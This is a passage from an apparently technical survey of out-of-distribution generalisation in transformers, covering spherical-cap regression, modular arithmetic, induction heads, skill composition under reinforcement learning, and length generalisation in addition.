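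The researchers trained 12 transformers on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°. They tested each one on 5°-wide bands of the sphere at increasing distances from the pole. Models trained on caps with half-angles below about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low in every band, including the one around the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this change came at about 135°.

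A 120° cap covers more of the sphere than its angle may suggest. For each cap, the table gives the share of a ten-dimensional sphere it covers, the angle between the opposite pole and the nearest vector in the cap, and the expected squared error from using that vector instead of the true one.

| Half-angle of cap | Share of sphere covered | Distance to opposite pole | Error of nearest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
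| 45° | 0.7% | 135° | 3.41 |
| 90° | 50% | 90° | 2.00 |
| 120° | 94% | 60° | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 45° | 0.59 |

The general solution appeared only when the training tasks covered nearly all of the sphere's area. It still required substantial extrapolation, because a task at the opposite pole is 60° from any training task. Area does not seem to control the change, since Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. Models trained with half-angles of 45° or more had some success outside their caps, though they worked everywhere only at much larger half-angles.

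### Why the Bayes-optimal predictor fails outside the cap

As in the earlier example of the arc, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives no weight to vectors outside its training region. Its estimate is an average over the cap:

ŵ = ∫ w L(w) p(w) dw / ∫ L(w) p(w) dw

L(w) is the probability of the observed outputs if w is the true vector, and the prior p(w) is uniform inside the cap and zero outside.

Suppose that the half-angle is 120° and the true task is at 180°. Given enough noise-free examples, the estimate settles on one of the nearest allowed vectors, which lie on the rim of the cap, 60° away. Because the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the estimated and true vectors:

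|ŵ − w|² = 2 − 2cos 60° = 1

Always answering zero would also give an error of 1, so the optimal predictor for the training distribution does no better here than one that ignores the examples. The transformer's error was close to zero.

Goddard and colleagues write that the Bayes-optimal estimate must lie in the cap. This is strictly true only when the examples determine one best vector. With noise, the predictor may average several vectors from different parts of the rim, and their average lies inside the sphere, closer to the true task. Even then, the error cannot fall below 0.25, because no average of cap vectors comes within 0.5 of the opposite pole.

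To extrapolate, the transformer has to depart from this predictor, but when the cap is wide, doing so raises the training loss very little. Least squares is exact after ten noise-free examples, so information about the cap can help only earlier in the prompt, and a cap that covers 94% of the sphere gives little information. Noise would keep that information useful for longer, which fits the later change at 135°. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why the change comes at 120° in particular.

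### What specialisation gains

Knowing the training region helps much more when the cap is narrow. With k noise-free examples and k below ten, least squares picks the shortest vector that fits, and its average error is 1 − k/10, or 0.5 after five examples. A predictor specialised to a 15° cap can use the pole as its estimate, which keeps its error to at most 2 − 2cos 15° ≈ 0.07 before it has any examples.

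The trained models showed this advantage on short prompts from their own caps, where models trained on caps with half-angles up to about 90° did better than least squares. On long prompts, the model for the 15° cap did worse. Models above the transition performed much like least squares, although their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten examples. Early in training on narrow caps, the network used only the part of each input that points towards the pole.

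Other restrictions on the tasks offer similar gains. If all weight vectors in a 20-dimensional problem lie in a known five-dimensional subspace, five noise-free examples are usually enough instead of 20. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on tasks with a shared subspace. Attention in the last layer closely resembled the weighting that an ideal method would use if given the subspace in advance. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) reports that such specialisation made its theoretical model better on tasks from the training distribution but less robust outside it.

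### Number and spread together

The number of training functions can vary independently of the width of the region they come from. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models to compare these two kinds of variety, with four models for each combination of 12 half-angles and ten list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 functions. To compare caps of different sizes, they divided each error by the largest possible error and counted a result below 0.01 as good.

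The models fell into three groups. Models trained on too few functions did well only on those functions and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on more functions from a narrow cap handled new functions inside the cap but failed outside it. Models trained on many functions from a wide cap handled new functions both inside and outside it. Results with few training functions were especially poor when the cap was wide, because the functions were then far apart.

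In this experiment, about 2,000 functions were enough for good results on the opposite side of the sphere. This does not contradict the much higher threshold of Raventós and colleagues, which measures the list length at which further training stops pulling the model back towards the list. The models on the sphere also trained on about 7 million prompts, compared with 128 million in the basic run of the earlier study, so some of the shorter lists might have produced specialised models after longer training.

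The 120° transition depended little on the dimension of the tasks or the depth of the network. It occurred at about the same angle in transformers with two, three and ten layers. The models generalised more easily to shorter weight vectors than to distant directions. Models trained with half-angles of about 45° or more worked on vectors of length less than one, although every training vector had length one.

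Goddard and colleagues also varied the form of the problem, with these approximate results:

| Problem | Half-angle at the change |
|---|---|
| Linear function, no noise | 120° |
| Linear function, noise variance 0.25 | 135° |
| Classification by the sign of w·x | 135° |
| Small ReLU network, all parameters on one sphere | 60° |
| Small ReLU network, one sphere per layer | 135° |
| Linear function, with the cap restricting inputs instead of weights | 105° |

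The small networks had three inputs and 12 parameters in total. The 60° figure is low partly because of how the researchers sampled the parameters. Near both poles, the output layer's weights are close to zero, so the functions there are nearly flat and resemble one another, even though the poles are far apart by angle. The transition for restricted inputs was also less clear than the others. The angle therefore depends on the problem and on how the angle is measured, but behaviour changed from specialised to general in every problem.

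### Modular arithmetic

In linear regression, a nearby function gives nearly the right answer, so a model can seem to succeed on a new task by using an old one. Modular arithmetic removes this possibility. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used functions of the form

z = ax + by mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. They set p = 29 in most experiments, so a and b each take a value from 0 to 28, and each of the 841 pairs (a, b) is one task. For (a, b) = (3, 5), the inputs x = 4 and y = 6 give 12 + 30 = 42, and z is 13. Any two different tasks agree on only 1 in 29 inputs, about the rate of random guessing. Retrieving the most similar training task is therefore almost useless for a new one.

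A prompt contained up to 32 solved examples and never stated a or b. He and colleagues held back some pairs (a, b) and some input pairs (x, y) from training so that they could test new inputs to familiar tasks separately from new tasks. A transformer with six blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a small feedforward network, showed four patterns of behaviour. It could succeed on familiar inputs to familiar tasks only, on any inputs to familiar tasks, on familiar inputs to any task, or on any inputs to any task.

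The number of training tasks mainly determined whether the model could handle unseen pairs (a, b). It began to do so at about 256 training tasks, or 30% of all pairs. As this ability improved, accuracy on the training tasks declined. He et al. infer that a model trained on few tasks matches the prompt to a stored pair, while a model trained on more tasks than it can store has to work out the pair from the examples.

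The training data were more structured than ordinary text. The researchers chose training pairs in groups of four that form a rectangle in the table of all pairs. They included every training task equally often in each batch and used the same inputs for all tasks. With randomly sampled batches, the model learned none of the tasks, so variety alone was not enough, and the threshold of 256 applies to this arrangement of the data.

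A model needed at least two blocks to succeed on unseen pairs. The two-block model had so little capacity that it went directly from memorisation to success on new tasks, skipping the stage of handling new inputs only on familiar tasks. Deeper models were easier to train, but with 256 training tasks the six-block model learned to solve unseen pairs and then lost the ability as training continued. With the same number of tasks, the four-block model kept the ability to the end and the two-block model failed on unseen pairs. The six-block model also kept the ability when it had more training tasks. The researchers had to stop some runs early to preserve the ability, so a test at the end of training can miss an ability that the model had earlier.

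### Why a general solution can appear first and then disappear

Raventós and colleagues had seen the same sequence in linear regression. When their smaller network trained on lists shorter than its threshold, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved towards dMMSE. The turning point came later for longer lists, at a training step roughly proportional to the square root of M. Above the threshold, the predictions did not turn towards dMMSE, even after two million steps.

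Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive this order mathematically for a simpler kind of data. A topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the K words in a vocabulary. Each training document uses one of D topics and consists of T words drawn independently from it. A specialised predictor works out which of the D topics the document uses. A general predictor ignores the list of topics and estimates the probability that word a comes next from the t words so far:

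(number of times a has occurred + 1) / (t + K)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that appears six times in the first ten gets a probability of 7/14, or one half. This calculation works equally well for a new topic.

The two predictors need different amounts of training data. The specialised one depends on about D × K probabilities, and its average excess loss after N documents is about

DK / (2NT)

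Specialisation therefore needs more training words than there are probabilities to learn. The general predictor needs an amount of data that depends on the vocabulary and does not grow with the number of topics. With many topics, the general predictor appears first and lasts longer before the specialised one replaces it. In one experiment with K = 32, D = 512 and T = 128, the number of training words equals the number of probabilities at only 128 documents. One-layer transformers closely followed the theory, which had no fitted parameters.

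According to this theory, a sufficiently flexible and well-trained network must eventually specialise if it trains on a finite list of topics. The regression results above the threshold are hard to reconcile with this. A list of 2¹⁵ functions with eight coefficients each contains about 262,000 numbers, and training supplied about two billion solved examples. By a similar count, the data were more than sufficient for specialisation, but extra training moved the network away from it. The count is only a rough guide, because the theory concerns topics and not regression, but it suggests that the network or the training procedure prevented specialisation, rather than a shortage of data.

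A network's capacity is one such limit, and enlarging the smaller regression model raised its threshold, but capacity cannot be the only factor. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences in which a table gives the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. With few training tables, the network learned to distinguish between the tables it had memorised, even when its internal representation had room for every entry of a new table.

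### Theories of which new tasks are within reach

Besides the number of training tasks, their directions matter. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified transformer can handle new tasks in the joint span of its training subspaces. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, add a formula for tasks outside that span. If the training subspaces together have q dimensions and the test subspace is tilted away from them by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

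q sin²θ + σ²

At θ = 0, noise is the only source of error. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at θ = 30° and 10 at θ = 90°, where the model does no better than always answering zero. The error grows with θ because the network learns to keep only the directions that occur in training tasks, so it loses whatever part of a new task lies outside them.

The proof is for a single layer of linear attention and very long prompts. Such a layer can only stretch or shrink the estimate along fixed directions, so it cannot represent a rule such as "the task lies in one subspace or the other, but never between them". By default, it covers the space between them too. A deeper transformer could in principle learn that rule and fail between the subspaces, but a six-layer transformer tested with up to 150 examples per prompt did not, and its errors followed the theory.

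The six-layer transformer also handled weighted sums of three cosine functions after training on each function separately. By contrast, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a transformer trained on single sine and cosine functions did poorly on most sums. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured errors after 31 to 40 examples, but it is unclear whether this explains the different results.

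The formula fits the failure that Hill and colleagues found when test tasks used dimensions absent from training, but it does not explain the results on the sphere. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that together span all ten dimensions, so the theory would predict that models can generalise to every task at every half-angle. Yet models trained on narrow caps failed on tasks outside them.

Even in theory, a model may not generalise to new inputs that span the same space as its training inputs. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one layer of standard attention whose training inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors. At test time, the tasks stay the same but the inputs come from a different set. If the new set is perpendicular to the old one, the layer does no better than random guessing. This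 can also happen when both sets span the same space. Suppose training uses the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test uses (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The query (1, 1)/√2 matches both training inputs equally well. By the paper's formula, attention then gives equal weight to the two test inputs, so the layer predicts the average of their outputs instead of the correct output.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, measure how well training and test tasks match without a sharp boundary between inside and outside. They describe each set of tasks by its covariance matrix, which records how much the weight vectors vary in each direction. A simple measure of mismatch in d dimensions is

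tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) / d

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Suppose training tasks in two dimensions have variance 1.6 in the first direction and 0.4 in the second. Test tasks with the same variances give a mismatch of 1. If all the test variance, 2 in total, is in the first direction, the mismatch is 0.625, and if it is all in the second, it is 2.5. Tasks along a well-practised direction can therefore be easier than the training distribution itself.

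The full measure also accounts for the limited numbers of training tasks and examples. Letey and colleagues derived it for simplified linear attention, but its rank correlation with the errors of a two-layer transformer using standard attention was still 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple measure.

According to this theory, adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks lie in directions where the training tasks vary little, because the model learns more precisely that those directions rarely matter. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks use can work better than matching the test distribution.

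These results rest on strong assumptions. The dimension, the prompt length and the number of training tasks all grow large together, and the inputs within a prompt are independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, relax the independence assumption and find that a prompt with correlated inputs works like a shorter prompt with independent ones, if the query is independent of the examples.

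The tasks in the alignment theory also come from bell curves centred on zero, which make w and −w equally likely. Such a distribution cannot describe a cap that surrounds one pole and leaves out the opposite one, so none of these theories explains the change near 120° found in experiments.

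## Building new functions from known steps

A model can sometimes compute a function that had zero probability in training by applying familiar operations one after another. Suppose training covers an operation f that reverses a word and an operation g that doubles each letter, but never the two together. A model can still compute the combined function correctly if it works out f("cat") = "tac" and then g("tac") = "ttaacc". This is composition, in which one operation acts on the output of another, whereas every function in the weighted sums discussed earlier acts on the same input.

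Composition can greatly reduce training because the model doesn't have to learn every chain of operations separately. With 25 operations, there are 625 ways to chain two and 15,625 ways to chain three. But a model that has learned each operation may still fail on a chain. It has to store the intermediate result in a form the next operation can use, and that result may be unlike any input it was trained on for that operation.

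### Keeping one rule after another is broken

An earlier paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), combined rules instead of operations. It extended the first section's test with strings of a's and b's to five kinds of network and six artificial languages, each with two rules. As before, the prompts broke one rule, and the researchers checked whether the continuations obeyed the other, an ability they called rule extrapolation.

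Transformers did best on the four languages with more complex grammars, such as those with matching brackets. On the two simplest languages, both of which require an even number of a's, they did worse than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time. In one of these languages, every string also has to start with b. When prompts started with a instead, the LSTMs' strings had an even number of a's 86% of the time. The transformers' strings did 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The transformers reached only 39% on prompts that broke no rule, so they had not learned to keep the number of a's even. Their results also varied widely between training runs.

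Mészáros and colleagues attribute rule extrapolation to a preference for simple rules. While learning the strings of a's and b's, a transformer first produced strings that obeyed the easier rule, and only later produced just those that obeyed both. A network that learns rules one at a time might keep following one after a prompt has broken the other.

### How two attention layers copy a new pattern

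In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) traced composition inside a network using a simple copying task. Each training sequence had 64 tokens and contained the same segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, with random tokens around both copies. The network could predict the second copy by looking up what came next in the first. The test sequences were out of distribution because their repeated segments had 25 tokens and all tokens were equally common, whereas in training some tokens were much more common than others.

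A two-layer, attention-only transformer learned to do this. For about 2,000 training steps, it mostly learned which tokens were common, which helped on sequences like those in training but not on the test. Then its errors on both fell abruptly. A transformer with one attention layer learned only which tokens were common.

To see why two layers are needed, suppose a sequence contains A B C and later A B, so the next token should be C.

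1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies information about the token there. The position that holds C now also records that B came before it. The component that does this is a previous-token head.
2. In the second layer, attention from the last B goes to the position that records a preceding B. That position holds C, so the network predicts C. This component is an induction head.

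The second step works only if an earlier layer has recorded the preceding token. Neither step depends on which tokens the segment contains or how long it is, so the network could copy segments unlike those in training.

The two layers also have to represent tokens in compatible ways. Let y be the vector for the preceding token and x the vector for the current one. The first layer writes y with a matrix W_OV, and the second compares the result with x using a matrix W_QK, which gives the score

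xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

If the product of the two matrices is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is roughly proportional to x·y, which tends to be highest when x and y are the same token. The product took this form at about the time the errors fell. The main directions the first layer writes to also lined up with those the second layer reads from.

As with the regression tasks in the previous section, the network needed enough variety in its training data. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the network did not learn to copy in general within 20,000 steps. With a small pool, it could memorise the segments instead.

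### Induction heads in large models

Song and colleagues also tested whether pretrained language models depend on induction heads. They ranked each model's attention heads by how strongly they acted as induction heads on repeated random tokens, then switched off the top 50. One type of prompt described an argument between Henry and Blake and ended with "Afterwards Henry said to", so the right answer was Blake. Another version replaced the names with arbitrary symbols such as #$. Switching off the induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the version with symbols but had little effect on the one with names. Switching off 50 random heads reduced accuracy on the symbol version much less.

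Zhong, in a blog post about the research, suggests that models answer familiar prompts from memorised facts but also need induction heads for unfamiliar ones. The results on school mathematics problems do not fit this explanation as well. Switching off 250 induction heads cut the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 89% to 51% on ordinary problems and from 96% to 51% on problems with symbols in place of names and objects. Switching off 250 random heads instead left accuracy on the ordinary problems at 87%. The ordinary problems may also need induction heads because the model solves them in written steps and has to copy earlier results. The symbol problems came from only 12 templates, and the intact model scored no lower on them than on the ordinary ones, so they are a weak test of unfamiliar reasoning.

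Large models have many previous-token heads and induction heads in different layers. Song and colleagues propose that these heads share a "common bridge representation", a small subspace of the model's activations into which earlier heads write and from which later heads read. They tested this idea with two interventions on copying:

- They shuffled the W_QK matrices among the induction heads, which made correct predictions only slightly less probable. Replacing these matrices with ones from random other heads made correct predictions much less probable.
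- They estimated the shared subspace and edited a quarter of all attention heads. In most models, this subspace had one twentieth of the available dimensions. Accuracy fell only mildly when the edited heads could use nothing but the subspace, and it fell drastically when they could use everything except the subspace.

This is good evidence that the subspace carries most of the information needed for copying. The evidence that it supports composition in general is weaker, because all four tasks the researchers tested involve looking up something earlier in the prompt.

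### Interchangeable fragments

Copying uses one operation that works the same way for every token. Other knowledge has no such regularity, and a learner has to pick it up item by item. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied the composition of operations of this kind. They used random lookup tables f₁ and f₂ and trained networks on

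t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The training data contained the three inputs and the output t, but not the intermediate result b = f₁(x₁, x₂). A learner can still notice that some pairs of inputs always have the same effect. Suppose the training data include these examples:

A B E → 7
C D E → 7
A B F → 2

The pairs A B and C D give the same output when followed by E, so a learner might treat them as interchangeable and infer that C D F gives 2. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them. Here, k is 1.

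The coverage of a training set is every input reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments one or more times. Here C D F is covered, and C D G would be too if the training data also contained A B G. Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before they train a network. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps, so pattern matching cannot be reliable outside the coverage.

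The main test used 50 possible tokens and a transformer trained from scratch on 10,000 examples. The network got a test input right sooner when more shared contexts supported it. This makes sense because a single shared context is weak evidence. With random tables, two pairs with different intermediate results still agree in about one context in 50. For k = 1, about 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test input that used familiar table entries, but the network needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right.

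Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing however long the network trained. These test inputs required table entries that never appeared in training, and because the tables were random, no learner could have worked those entries out. The failure is therefore little evidence about transformers in particular. The results inside the coverage are more informative, because there the training data contained the necessary information.

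### The cost of covering more combinations

Chang and colleagues also calculated how much data a pattern-matching learner needs. For n possible tokens, the number of training examples required to handle all new combinations of familiar table entries grows roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

With k = 2, the exponent is 2.25, and the measured exponent for the transformer was 2.26. Models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters had exponents between 2.13 and 2.28, so doubling the number of tokens required four to five times as much data at every model size.

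Training the network to write out intermediate results made the amount of data it needed grow more slowly with the number of tokens. For chains of three operations, the exponent of this growth fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required 3.4 times as much data instead of six times as much.

Composition was harder when one input affected the output in two ways. If x₂ goes into both f₁ and f₂, two pairs with the same intermediate result b are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. The transformer reached 96% accuracy on this task only after 36,000 passes through a dataset with most of the possible combinations. Even then, its activations grouped inputs by b and x₂ together, not by b alone. Writing out b improved accuracy, but the network still did not generalise perfectly under training conditions that were enough for the simpler task.

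These limits apply to learners that can only swap fragments. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise. A learner could use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or reuse the same operation at different positions in a chain. The experiment excluded both by using two separate random tables. Addition has both kinds of regularity, so failure on random tables does not imply failure on addition.

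### When examples outweigh an unfamiliar instruction

Pretrained models can also receive instructions and solved examples in the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse what happens when the instruction or the whole task is outside the support of the training distribution. They treat in-context learning as a way of inferring which familiar task produced the prompt. The probability of each task is proportional to

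prior probability × fit to the instruction × fit to the examples

Speakers of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model trained on a lot of code may associate the word with undoing a change. Suppose the word "revert" in an instruction favours "undo" by 1,000 to 1, and each solved example favours "reply" by 4 to 1. After five examples, the two meanings are about equally probable, and after ten, "reply" is ahead by about 1,000 to 1. The instruction has a fixed effect, while the evidence from the examples keeps growing. But if every example comes with a different misleading instruction, the misleading evidence grows too, and more examples may not help.

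The calculation breaks down if the instruction never occurred with the intended task in training. The fit between them is then exactly zero, and no number of examples can make up for that. Tong and colleagues address this by assuming that the effect of familiar instructions extends smoothly to unfamiliar ones. The training distribution does not determine this extension, so their mathematical guarantee depends on the assumption. It also requires the real model to stay close to the idealised predictor.

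One experiment compared consistent and varying instructions by giving a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters up to 50 solved additions written with the wrong operator. When the operator was always ×, the probability of the correct digits changed sharply with the first examples and later settled. When the operator varied between ×, / and −, the probability still jumped sharply after many examples. These results fit the theory, but the experiment used only one addition problem as its query.

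Examples are most useful when they rule out competing tasks. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" fits only "name the largest city". In a similar task about countries and sports, a Qwen3 model reached 60% accuracy with eight examples that clearly identified the rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

### Following a plan made of familiar steps

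More examples cannot help if the whole task has a prior probability of zero. The Bayes-optimal predictor failed on the 200° task for the same reason. Tong and colleagues show that a model can still carry out such a task if it consists of familiar subtasks. The model does one subtask at a time and uses each result as the input to the next. With K subtasks and N worked examples of each, the total error is at most

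Σ_k [β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k]

where the sum runs over all K subtasks. The rate α_k measures how quickly the examples identify subtask k, and β_k covers difficulties that do not depend on N. The last term, ε_k, is the difference between the real model and the idealised predictor. More examples reduce the exponential part but not necessarily ε_k, and a single bad step can account for most of the total.

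The theory assumes that someone has supplied the right plan. Tong and colleagues say that they study how a model carries out a plan, not how it discovers one. For a task that nobody has broken down before, finding the steps could be the hardest part.

Even with a correct plan, small errors add up. If a plan has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole plan succeeds in

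0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of cases. Without the assumption of independence, adding up the error rates guarantees only 50%. The true figure could be as high as 95% if all the steps failed on the same problems. To reach 95% overall with independent errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Tong and colleagues tested two plans for adding seven-digit numbers with a small Llama model. One plan used only operations on which they had trained the model: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step that combined the results. For example, a plan of this kind could add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678 as follows:

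1. Add the first six digits of each number: 123,456 + 234,567 = 358,023.
2. Multiply by ten: 3,580,230.
3. Add the last digits: 7 + 8 = 15.
4. Combine the results: 3,580,245.

The other plan required the model to add seven-digit numbers along the way, which it could not do reliably. This plan gave worse results than asking the model for the answer directly. A plan therefore helps only if the model can do the steps.

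### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

A model that isn't given a plan must first recognise that a task is a composition of steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that when models learn a composite task from examples, it is crucial that they recognise the composition and match each skill to the right step. Several researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach models to recognise compositions. In this kind of training, the model generates attempts, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes successful attempts more likely.

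Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that transform strings. They gave each function a meaningless name so that a model could not use the name to guess what the function did. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

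The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions for all 25 functions. In a second stage, they showed the model only function names and inputs, and compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning also starts from the model's own attempts, but it keeps only the correct ones and trains on them by next-token prediction. The tests used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

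| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1% to 15%. Both the method and the training problems mattered, since reinforcement learning on single functions did not produce these gains. Still, accuracy fell quickly as chains grew. If every step succeeded independently at the same rate, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per step and 51% on chains of three. Measured accuracy on chains of three was 27%, which suggests longer chains add difficulties beyond the accumulation of errors.

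With more attempts, the original model largely caught up with the model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs, but on chains of five functions the gap grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, but in that case the original model should have caught up on the longer chains too. Before the second stage, most failures on chains of three came from ignoring the composition. After reinforcement learning on pairs, these errors disappeared, and the most common failure was carrying out a single function incorrectly.

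The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string compositions alone, it solved 35%. The same training did not help a model that lacked the basic skills.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) reached a similar result in a setting where they knew the whole pretraining distribution. Reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts, while rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence from less artificial problems. Training on pairs of existing problems, in which the answer to the first becomes part of the second, improved accuracy on chains of three problems and on standard tests.

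The difficulty of a composition depends on its shape as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and described each solution as a tree of operations. The models generalised to problems with more numbers and to new tree shapes, but they learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. Some unbalanced trees remained difficult even when they were no deeper than others.

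### What a model needs before reinforcement learning

Training a model on separate steps is often not enough to teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training on sequences of operations. Single-operation training did not reliably improve performance on sequences, whereas training on sequences usually helped with both. They attribute this partly to the intermediate states of a long sequence, which can differ from the inputs in single-operation training.

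Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report results in *Select and Improve* that seem to contradict the string experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic modulo 11, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The reinforcement learning helped a lot if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only separate problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they noted the tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

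The starting difficulty may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could already solve fairly often given many attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three. If a model almost never succeeds, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Neither group tested this explanation directly, and their models and tasks also differed.

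Supervised training can also teach composition, if it has suitable data. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models label hard problems by combining their own answers to easier parts, then trained the models on these labels and repeated the process. As in the theory of Tong and colleagues, the researchers supplied the way to break problems into parts. A small transformer trained this way progressed from adding numbers of up to seven digits to adding numbers of 23 digits.

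The method depended heavily on the accuracy of the parts. In a navigation task, models learned to find routes through up to 13 connected rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on larger layouts, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

Combining correct partial answers with a wrong rule produced wrong labels. To label 1160 + 2245, for example, the method added 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joined the results to get 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 carries into the next block. Removing such cases from the training data restored progress, and the model could still solve new sums with these carries. But when the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol, filtering did not help with runs much longer than those in the parts, because no correct label contained them.

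Shin and colleagues also used this training briefly before reinforcement learning. It helped most on tasks where the model's own attempts rarely succeeded, which fits the idea that a model needs some initial success at composition before reinforcement learning can improve it.

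## Inputs longer than any seen in training

Addition works on numbers of any length, but a model can only train on sums up to some maximum length. Length generalisation is the ability to stay correct beyond that maximum. Shin and colleagues' small transformer reached 23-digit sums only because the researchers kept making new training labels for longer problems. Without such help, transformers trained on short sums usually fail on longer ones, even though the same few steps solve both.

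### What changes when a sum gets longer

Written addition goes from right to left. At each place i, the two digits a_i and b_i and the incoming carry c_i determine the answer digit and the next carry:

s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i
answer digit = s_i mod 10
c_{i+1} = 1 if s_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give 381 + 619 as an example of a sum in which every place produces a carry:

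1. Units: 1 + 9 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. Tens: 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. Hundreds: 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
4. Thousands: write the carried 1. The answer is 1000.

Adding a digit to the front of each number in 381 + 619 to make 4381 + 5619 adds one more step of the same kind, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. An ordinary computer program would run its loop once more. A transformer cannot do that within a single prediction because it has a fixed number of layers. The longer sum also moves matching digits from four tokens apart to five, if every digit is a token.

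The order of writing causes a further difficulty, because a model normally writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, and that digit can depend on every digit of the numbers being added. For example, 381 + 619 is 1000 but 380 + 619 is 999, so changing the last digit of the first number changes the first digit of the answer. In longer numbers, such an effect can span more digits.

### A regular rule that is not addition

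A model that fails on longer sums may still have learned an exact rule. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers. They wrote the answers with the units digit first and padded all numbers with zeros to a fixed width (349 became 00349), so each place value had the same position in every input. The model soon solved almost 100% of unseen three-digit sums, but its accuracy on longer sums was 0% throughout training.

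The wrong answers followed a simple rule:

(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

A model trained to add numbers below 1000 ignored the thousands digits when given four-digit numbers. For 1349 + 2705, it gave 1054 (349 + 705) instead of 4054. Its outputs matched this rule for all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. Ignoring the thousands digits gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 1000, so the training data fit both rules equally well. A model trained on three-digit multiplication also ignored the thousands digits.

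In another version of the experiment, the tens digit was always zero in training, and the model ignored it in tests. Length cannot explain that result, since every three-digit number has a tens digit. The model apparently ignored any place that had never varied. The padding kept matching digits at a constant distance, so the experiment tests this cause of failure separately from the problem of finding the right digits.

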